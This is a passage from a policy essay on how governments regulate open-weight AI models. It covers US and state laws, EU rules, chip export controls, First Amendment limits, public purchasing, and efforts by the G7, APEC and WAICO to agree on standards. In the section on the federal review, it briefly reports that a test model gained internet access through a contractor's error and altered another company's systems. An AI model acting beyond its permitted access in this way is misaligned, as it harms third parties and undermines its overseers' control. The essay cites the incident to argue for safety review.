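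In the US, by contrast, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government in July 2024 to monitor the risks of open models and build the capacity to respond, but not to restrict the weights at that time.

The advice to keep gathering evidence reflected an American lead that has since disappeared. It has held up better than the assumption that Americans would publish the best models. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of the same report, describes many American open models as more advanced than most closed models from other countries. NTIA worried that rival states would use American weights for military purposes, and hoped that other countries would build on American models instead of Chinese ones. It thought open American weights might spread democratic values, but warned that this was "not a given".

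States acted before Congress did. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They must publish a report when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

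California's law has no exemption for open weights. Letting others copy or modify a model counts as deployment, so a developer that publishes weights has the same duties as one that sells access. But the state cannot block a release, and the law's computing threshold is ten times the EU's. The hypothetical model with 40 trillion training tokens would be presumed to be a systemic-risk model in the EU, but it would use only about an eighth of the computing needed for California's law to apply. Many efficient open models may therefore not be covered by California's law.

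### The federal review and the bills in Congress

The main federal check on new models is the voluntary review that the White House presented in August 2026, which reportedly excludes open weights. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, criticizes this exclusion using the example of Meta. During testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 gained internet access through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Publishing them would exempt the newer model from the review, even though it could fail in the same way and Meta could no longer withdraw it.

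Reviewers can test an open model with its safeguards removed, which helps answer the common objection that testing the safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. That reply is weaker because a closed developer can detect such attempts and close the account.

Several bills would replace the voluntary review with law. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, 2026). In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the news site Transformer compares three other proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous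 models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

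The power to block an open model is much less useful after its weights are published. Requiring approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, therefore suits open models better than a power to intervene later, provided that publishing weights counts as a release. It would also be the harshest of these measures for open-model developers, because a slow regulator could delay a model until it was out of date.

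The SAFE AI Act's liability rule raises the harder problem of assigning fault. If someone fine-tunes an open model and runs it as an agent, and the agent breaks into a company's computer systems, a court would have to decide whether the fault was in the original weights, the fine-tuning or the software around the model. Developers might stop publishing models if they were liable in every case, but if they were never liable, they would have little reason to test how their models behave after small changes. The EU's distinction between large and small modifications could help, though a court would also need to consider how foreseeable the change was.

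None of these bills could put evaluators inside a laboratory in China, so American law has to reach foreign developers through the things they need from other people.

### Chips

Suppose a laboratory in Shenzhen with no staff or property in Europe or the United States trains a large model in a rented data centre in Malaysia and uploads the weights to Hugging Face. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer loses control of its weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

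The earliest one is the supply of chips. The rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put into effect on 19 November 2026 targets arrangements like this laboratory's. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), controlled chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on shipping chips.

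The US government could therefore slow the laboratory down before it has a model to publish, but without knowing whether the model would be dangerous. The laboratory could also turn to Chinese chips, as Meituan did. According to an analysis on the law and policy site Just Security, export controls can gain time but can't determine who leads in AI once innovation spreads through open weights. That time is useful if defenders use it to repair software, but a chip rule has no effect on the weights once the model is trained.

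### Publication and the Entity List

American export law has generally not applied to published information. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *The open weight paradox* points out that the rule did not apply to published weights. Just Security connects this exclusion with the backlash against SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

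Under the exemption, an American company might have needed a licence to email its weights to one customer in Brazil, but it would not have needed one to post them for the whole world, including the Chinese army. The practical reason is that controlling information that everyone already has achieves nothing. But this leaves ordinary export rules weakest when a developer decides to publish, which is the decision that matters most. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 avoided the problem only because Anthropic had not published the weights.

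American export rules do not normally cover a Chinese laboratory that publishes its own work, but the EU's AI Act does, because it treats offering a model for download in the EU as putting it on the market. The Commission could fine the laboratory, but would have trouble collecting from a company with no European property or customers. The laboratory could also clearly exclude the EU in its licence. A company that then built the model into a product and sold it in Europe would become the provider and take on the duties, even though it knew little about how the model was trained.

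The United States could instead put the laboratory on the Entity List. Zhou found that by mid-October Washington had not used the list to punish distillation. The list limits what others may supply to a company, but it doesn't forbid Americans to use what the company gives away. For example, the Commerce Department listed Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025, and the company has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 for anyone to download. Listing more developers might make training harder for them, but it would not by itself stop Americans from using their weights.

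### Hosting sites and the First Amendment

Most people would get the model from Hugging Face, an American company, or use it through a cloud provider. MacCarthy argues that a ban could reach both and make a dangerous model as unattractive to ordinary users as other illegal goods on the dark web. He is probably right about businesses. Skilled attackers would look for another copy, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* notes that copies spread through mirror sites and file-sharing networks. NTIA pointed out that a country that bans open weights while others allow them would have to block foreign websites, a drastic step for a democracy.

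An American ban would also face a constitutional challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) starts from the premise that nobody knows whether weights count as speech. Vagle thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

The closest precedents concern computer code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not require the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing encryption software. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but another appeals court agreed in 2000 that source code can be protected speech. In 2001 a third court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

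Weights seem closer to the DVD program than to an essay, since no one can read them for their ideas. But people use models to get information and opinions, and Americans have a right to receive these from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office delivered communist propaganda from foreign countries only to people who asked for it. The laboratory in Shenzhen has no First Amendment rights in China, but Hugging Face and its American users have them and could go to court.

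The government's reasons for a ban would matter a great deal. Banning a model because it repeats Beijing's account of Tiananmen, even if that account is false, is much more likely to count as censorship than banning one because it helps people build biological weapons, which concerns what the model can do. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing TikTok's sale, relying on the Chinese government's possible access to Americans' data. That reasoning would not carry over easily to a downloaded model, which can run without sending data to China.

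If courts treated weights as speech, a licensing system would need strict procedures like those the Supreme Court required in a 1965 film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. These requirements would help hold officials accountable even if weights were not speech. They would also make it hard for officials to hold back a model for months while they worked out how to test it.

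### Cloud providers and business use

Governments can best control the largest models through cloud companies, because these models have to run in data centres. A government could order cloud companies not to offer a model and would not have to find every copy, though customers could move to a host in another country. November's chip rule limits the computing that Chinese companies can buy, but it does not stop American cloud providers from offering Chinese models to American customers.

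The government could also regulate the businesses that use the model. Under rules dating from 2019, the Commerce Department can block transactions in technology from foreign adversaries, and it used this power in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. The rules define a transaction to include use, so they would probably cover a business that had paid nothing for the model. However, the emergency-powers statute behind these rules doesn't allow the government to regulate the import of "informational materials". A company could argue that weights fall within that exception, and that question is no more settled than the one about speech.

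A rule on business use also depends on knowing which companies use the model, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found much of this use hard to track. Airbnb's chief executive said publicly in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen. A smaller company that said nothing and ran a renamed model on its own server would be much harder to find. However, regulators already inspect the systems of large banks and power companies.

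European law regulates business use of AI according to what the product does. If a company in Lyon used an open model to sort job applications, the rules for high-risk systems would apply, whatever the model's licence or country of origin. The July amendments postponed those rules until late 2027, so most of this control will not take effect until then.

### Public purchasing

A government has the most freedom when it is the customer. It can turn down a model without proving the model is dangerous, and the developer can still publish it. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year, and the Centre for Future Generations wants them to use some of it to build up European developers of open models. The Centre opposes a general requirement to buy open models, because closed ones will often be better.

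American lawmakers would mostly bar Chinese models from federal systems. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* that some EU agencies have instead been testing Chinese open-weight models on secure infrastructure. When the agencies run a model locally, they still need to test what it does and control who can use it.

A public buyer can also ask for information that the AI Act doesn't require. The Centre for Future Generations suggests preferring products with published safety evaluations over equally capable ones without them. A developer with a qualifying licence may be exempt from keeping technical documentation for regulators, but it would have a commercial reason to publish its test results if hospitals and tax offices required them before buying. This pressure would work less well on a laboratory that gives its model away and sells nothing to governments.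 The agency using the model, or the company hosting it for the agency, would then have to do the testing.

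## Could countries with different values agree on a standard for openness?

A public agency that runs a foreign model on its own machines has to test the model itself. It would have less work if countries described and tested open models in the same way. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies that includes the United States, Japan and France, has made a start on the descriptions. Its digital ministers approved a shared vocabulary for AI openness in Paris on 29 May 2026.

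### The G7's four labels

The G7 ministers call their *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language* "a non-binding reference", so countries don't have to change their laws and companies don't have to use the labels. The Open Source Initiative (2026), a nonprofit that maintains the traditional open-source definition, helped draft the text over three months and took part in the negotiations. The OECD was also involved, according to G7 France's *Le G7 s'engage pour un numérique responsable* (2026).

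The ministers agreed on four principles. First, the communities that build and use open-source technology have a central role in defining openness. Second, openness is a matter of degree. Third, it depends on several elements: restrictions on use, the weights, the code for running the model, the code for training it, and the training data. Fourth, anyone who calls a model open should at least state which parts are available and whether restrictions apply.

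The ministers then defined four labels, from most to least open:

- **Open Source AI with Open Data**: the weights, all the code and the full training data, under an open-source licence
- **Open Source AI**: the same, except that a detailed description can replace any data that the developer cannot legally or technically share
- **Open Weights AI**: the weights and the code for running the model, under an open-source licence
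- **Weights Available AI**: the same files, under a licence that restricts how people use them

The G7 reserves "Open Weights" for models with an open-source licence, so some well-known open-weight models get only the lowest label.

| Release | Licence | G7 label |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, from the American institute Ai2 | Apache 2.0, with training code and data also published | Open Source AI with Open Data |
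| GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | MIT | Open Weights AI |
| Kimi K3, from Moonshot | Moonshot's own; large sellers of model access need a separate agreement | Weights Available AI |
| Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta | Meta's own; forbids military use, among other things | Weights Available AI |

OLMo's label depends on the licence on its training data counting as open source. The ministers refer to existing lists of recognised licences, which were written mainly for software.

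In *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, the analyst firm RedMonk applied the labels to 40 models that were not closed. Half were Weights Available AI, half were Open Weights AI, and none earned either of the top two labels. DeepSeek came closest by publishing some of its training code. RedMonk left out OLMo, which it did not consider competitive enough. RedMonk concludes that the G7 has in effect replaced "open source AI" with "open weights" as the everyday term, since no leading model meets the stricter definition.

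The labels are useful to a company that wants to know whether it may sell a product built on a model, but they are a cruder guide for researchers. If a university published a model's weights, code and data but forbade commercial use, the model would get the same label as K3, whose training data is secret. A model whose developer forbade only weapons development would also get that label.

None of the five elements concerns safety, so a buyer can't learn from any of the labels whether someone has tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The ministers acknowledge that openness can raise security problems, but they leave the risks to future work and associate them with "AI that is not fully open". That association is odd, because an attacker can misuse a fully open model just as easily.

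### What the APEC ministers agreed

Eight weeks after the Paris meeting, ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) met in Chengdu, China. APEC's 21 members include China and Russia as well as three G7 countries, the United States, Japan and Canada. In the Chengdu Statement of 23 July (APEC, 2026), the ministers urged members to back open-source work that has "strong security assurance" during development and deployment. A forum on AI repeated the wording the next day in APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026).

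The ministers did not define strong security assurance, so people who understand it differently could all sign the statement without changing anything they do. An engineer might take the term to mean checking the code for flaws and making sure nobody has altered the files. An American official might think it rules out suppliers that answer to a hostile government, while a Chinese official might connect it with Xi Jinping's call for "security and controllability". Anthropic could read it as a requirement to test for cyber and biological risks.

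The word "deployment" adds another difficulty, because a developer can secure a model while building it, but once people have downloaded the weights, the security of each copy depends on whoever runs it. The ministers did not explain who would give the assurance at that stage.

The APEC ministers did not define "open-source models" either. Under the G7's labels, they would have endorsed OLMo but not K3, GLM-5.2 or Llama. The Chinese hosts probably did not mean that, since Chinese officials routinely call K3 open source. The statement still shows that Washington and Beijing can both endorse open models in general terms. It is much weaker evidence that they could agree on which models deserve support, particularly because the ministers also acknowledged their members' "different approaches" to AI policy.

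### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also lists Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

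China ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). It was the first country to do so. WAICO had 38 founding members by then, but a Foreign Ministry spokesman quoted by Xinhua still described the organisation as under preparation.

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body for former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting an open-source ecosystem. In July, Xinhua instead described the priority as training and technical help for developing countries, and said the organisation would encourage members to build an open-source ecosystem together. Xinhua also promised that membership would not place unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development. That promise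 makes it easier to join but is a poor basis for mandatory tests.

Supporting an ecosystem also doesn't commit a country to keep publishing weights. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, an analysis by He for the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that neither Xi's speech at the launch nor the announcement of WAICO explicitly committed China to open-source models. It predicts that China will stay open for now, while it is still catching up, but that its companies may protect their weights more closely if they take the lead.

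*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Slovak institute CEIAS, collects several experts' views of the organisation (WAICO). Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 thinks China will use it to make state control of information seem normal. He thinks WAICO can do this without replacing other institutions, by training officials and setting technical standards, and that its members can then promote the same approach elsewhere. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS points out that little is known about how WAICO will work or who will fund it. She thinks it could make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous tests, because some leading Chinese models are easier to misuse than comparable Western ones.

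Blablová's suggestion is plausible because most of WAICO's members will use other countries' models and would benefit from knowing what those models can do. Caster is more concerned about political content. WAICO could do good work on tests while also harming free expression.

### The OECD, the UN and the September summit

The OECD has contributed mostly economic analysis. The *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026) cites an OECD discussion paper on the benefits of AI openness, and in the Vision the ministers use the paper to argue that open-weight models can raise economic output and give countries more strategic independence. This argument gives governments a reason to want open models, but it doesn't commit them to a common rule.

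At a UN dialogue in July, China and the United States disagreed about the role of regulation. TNW, citing Reuters, reported that American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Chinese officials presented their country's cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce global inequality. A week later, at WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His statement supports wide participation in making the rules, which a government could favour whether it wanted more open models or fewer.

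The American and Chinese governments have found more common ground on misuse. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Taken literally, this aim is incompatible with publishing those models' weights, but Bessent probably had only the most dangerous models in mind. The two governments would then need some kind of test to decide which models those were.

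The presidents met again in Washington in September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But the White House said the two leaders had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). And they agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

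After someone misuses an open-weight model, one government could use a channel for reporting incidents to tell the other which flaws to repair, but the channel could not get the weights back. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe cybersecurity as one area where experts see room for cooperation, and mistrust as a main obstacle.

### Agreement on words and documents

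It is roughly true, as many assume, that governments with different values could agree on vocabulary, documentation and tests for dangerous capabilities, but not on the political content of a model's answers. However, documentation is harder than it looks, and the claim about political content needs a qualification.

The definition of openness divides companies more than political systems. The G7's terms favour Ai2 and Z.ai over Meta and Moonshot, so some American and Chinese developers gain while others lose. China also needs a definition for its own purposes, because its draft export rules would make it easier to publish open-source models and officials will have to decide whether a licence like K3's qualifies. They may well choose a broad definition to avoid penalising one of the country's leading developers.

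Democracies don't yet use the same terms either. The European Commission lets a developer forbid seriously dangerous uses and still qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption. The G7 would label that developer's model Weights Available AI, the lowest of its four classes. Each definition suits its purpose, but a company could reasonably describe the same model as open under EU rules and as restricted in a G7 report.

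The G7 may have agreed quickly because the labels have no legal consequences. Companies would have much more reason to dispute them if governments used them to award contracts or exemptions. A modest international standard could avoid some of these disputes by requiring developers to list what they have published and under what terms, as the fourth G7 principle recommends, without deciding which models count as "open".

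Governments can have different reasons for wanting the same documentation. A ministry in Brazil, Germany or China that plans to use a model would want to know what it can do, how the developer tested it and which model it was built on. The ministries don't need to share political values to want this information. The American chairmen's proposed AI bill of materials and Z.ai's framework with Concordia AI both reflect this interest.

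Training data is more contentious. The EU requires a summary of it, mainly to protect copyright holders. American developers have commercial and legal reasons to disclose little. A Chinese developer accused of distilling Claude would gain nothing by documenting where its examples came from, and China treats some data as too sensitive to export. The G7 would let developers describe data they cannot share, but the description has to cover where all the data came from and how they chose and filtered it. Few leading developers in any country disclose that much, so it may be harder to agree on training data than on dangerous capabilities.

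### Agreement on tests for dangerous capabilities

Governments do not need the same values to agree that criminals should not be able to make a pandemic virus. Amodei thinks cooperation with China may be possible for this reason. Results from tests of dangerous capabilities are also easier to compare than political judgements. If laboratories in two countries give a model the same vulnerable software and the same time limit, they should get similar results.

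Agreeing on a standard is harder for cyberattacks, because governments carry them out as well as suffer them. A test of how well a model breaks into foreign networks may reveal abilities that its government would rather keep secret. The United States and China could both want a strict rule for what criminals can download while keeping the strongest models for their own agencies. Such a rule would still reduce misuse, but it would not cover the secret government models that Amodei fears most.

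Someone also has to have access to the weights before publication. If an American agency asked Moonshot for an unreleased model, the company would have good reason to refuse, and under China's draft rules it would probably need an export licence to send one. American companies would be very unlikely to give theirs to a Chinese agency. Each country could instead test its own developers' models by a common method and share the results.

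Open weights make this arrangement easier to check. After a Chinese institute approved a model and the developer published it, testers in London or Tokyo could run the same tests on the same weights. They would be too late to stop that release, but they could expose a careless or dishonest approval. Outsiders couldn't check a closed model as thoroughly, because they would depend on whatever access the developer allowed.

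The bigger obstacle may be countries that build neither kind of model. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, reports that many middle powers and emerging economies worry more about dependence than about catastrophic misuse. The paper draws on a workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment. The June order against Fable 5 strengthened that view. These countries may see a testing regime as another way for a few governments to decide what everyone else can use.

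Stanford's researchers describe a bargain in which the United States would guarantee access to its best models in return for safety commitments. They doubt that many countries would currently trust the guarantee. Good open-weight models would also weaken the offer, since a country that can download something nearly as good has less reason to accept conditions. The researchers think attitudes could change if widely available models caused serious harm across borders, such as cyberattacks on essential services. The bank breaches in South Korea may have changed attitudes there, but they were probably too small to change many minds elsewhere.

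### Agreement on political content

Chinese and democratic governments disagree most about political content. A chatbot that gives a full account of the killings around Tiananmen cannot satisfy Chinese censors. The G7 and APEC ministers avoided the problem by leaving political content out.

Democracies would struggle to write a common standard of their own. The American order on neutral AI lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma, while the developers of Germany's Teuken wanted their model to reflect European values. An answer that fits one approach could conflict with the other, though neither government forbids the public to use a model that answers differently.

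Governments could agree on political content without sharing values by accepting that each may set its own rules at home. This fits China's preference for what it calls cyber sovereignty, in which each state controls its own part of the internet. Caster objects that in practice this legitimises state control of information and leaves out human rights. The arrangement would also fail for open-weight models, because a developer that changes a model to suit its domestic censor often releases the same model abroad, so the censor's rules also affect users there.

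A narrower standard might require developers to disclose which topics they have trained a model to avoid and on whose instructions. Democracies could probably agree to this, since American agencies can already ask suppliers for a model's system prompt. The Chinese government is very unlikely to agree, because a list of forbidden topics would be politically sensitive. Democracies could still get much of the same information without China's consent by testing published models with paired questions, as Liu and colleagues did, and making the results public.

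### A standard with or without China

Amodei argues that testing has to be global, because attackers can download a dangerous model from whichever country allows it. The usual objection is that terms acceptable to every government would be too weak to matter. When ministers look for words that everyone can accept, the result can be as vague as "strong security assurance", which APEC left undefined.

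Both arguments depend on where the developers are. Suppose five developers each have a 30% chance of publishing a dangerous model next year if no rule applies. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them publishes is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

If three of the five are in democracies and a strict standard stops all three, the chance rises to 0.7² = 49%. A weaker universal standard that lowers every developer's chance of publishing to *q* would do better only if

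(1 − *q*)⁵ > 0.49,

which requires *q* to be below about 13%. The universal standard would have to remove more than half the risk from each developer.

But if four of the five developers are in China, a strict democratic standard leaves only a 0.7⁴ = 24% chance of avoiding a dangerous release. A universal standard does better if it lowers *q* from 30% to just under 25%. Because most of the leading open-weight models come from China, even fairly weak universal terms could prevent more dangerous releases than strict terms among democracies. But if all five developers could meet those terms without changing their plans, *q* would stay at 30% and the agreement would achieve nothing.

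This reasoning applies to tests for dangerous capabilities, because a single careless release can undo everyone else's restraint. Labels and documents are useful even if only some developers provide them. A clear description of GLM-5.2, for example, helps a hospital in Spain whether or not Moonshot describes K3 equally well. Democracies can therefore start with labels and documents before other countries agree, and lose little by doing so.

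Democracies could also set conditions for the models they buy, wherever the developers are. Stanford's researchers discuss a group of middle powers that would agree on standards for buying and deploying AI and pool their purchasing power, so that they need not rely on either the United States or China. The researchers expect these countries to struggle to act together and think Washington might try to stop them. Such a group could require both Chinese and American suppliers to provide test results and information about political restrictions. This would influence developers who want its members' business, but not those who only give their weights away.

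A universal minimum and a stricter democratic standard are compatible in principle, but companies might treat the minimum as sufficient and lobby against anything more. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, argues that widely used technology tends to set standards, so countries that build on Chinese models may adopt Chinese technical practices whatever agreements their governments sign. That gives democracies a reason to negotiate early, while developers still disagree about how to test and document their models.

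WAICO and the G7 are awkward places to agree on a standard, because each leaves out most of the other's members. APEC includes both the United States and China, and its digital ministers plan to meet next in 2027 in Vietnam, which has also signed the WAICO agreement. The ministers could start by defining "strong security assurance" for one narrow danger, such as help with biological weapons, and naming the tests a developer would have to run before publishing a model's weights.
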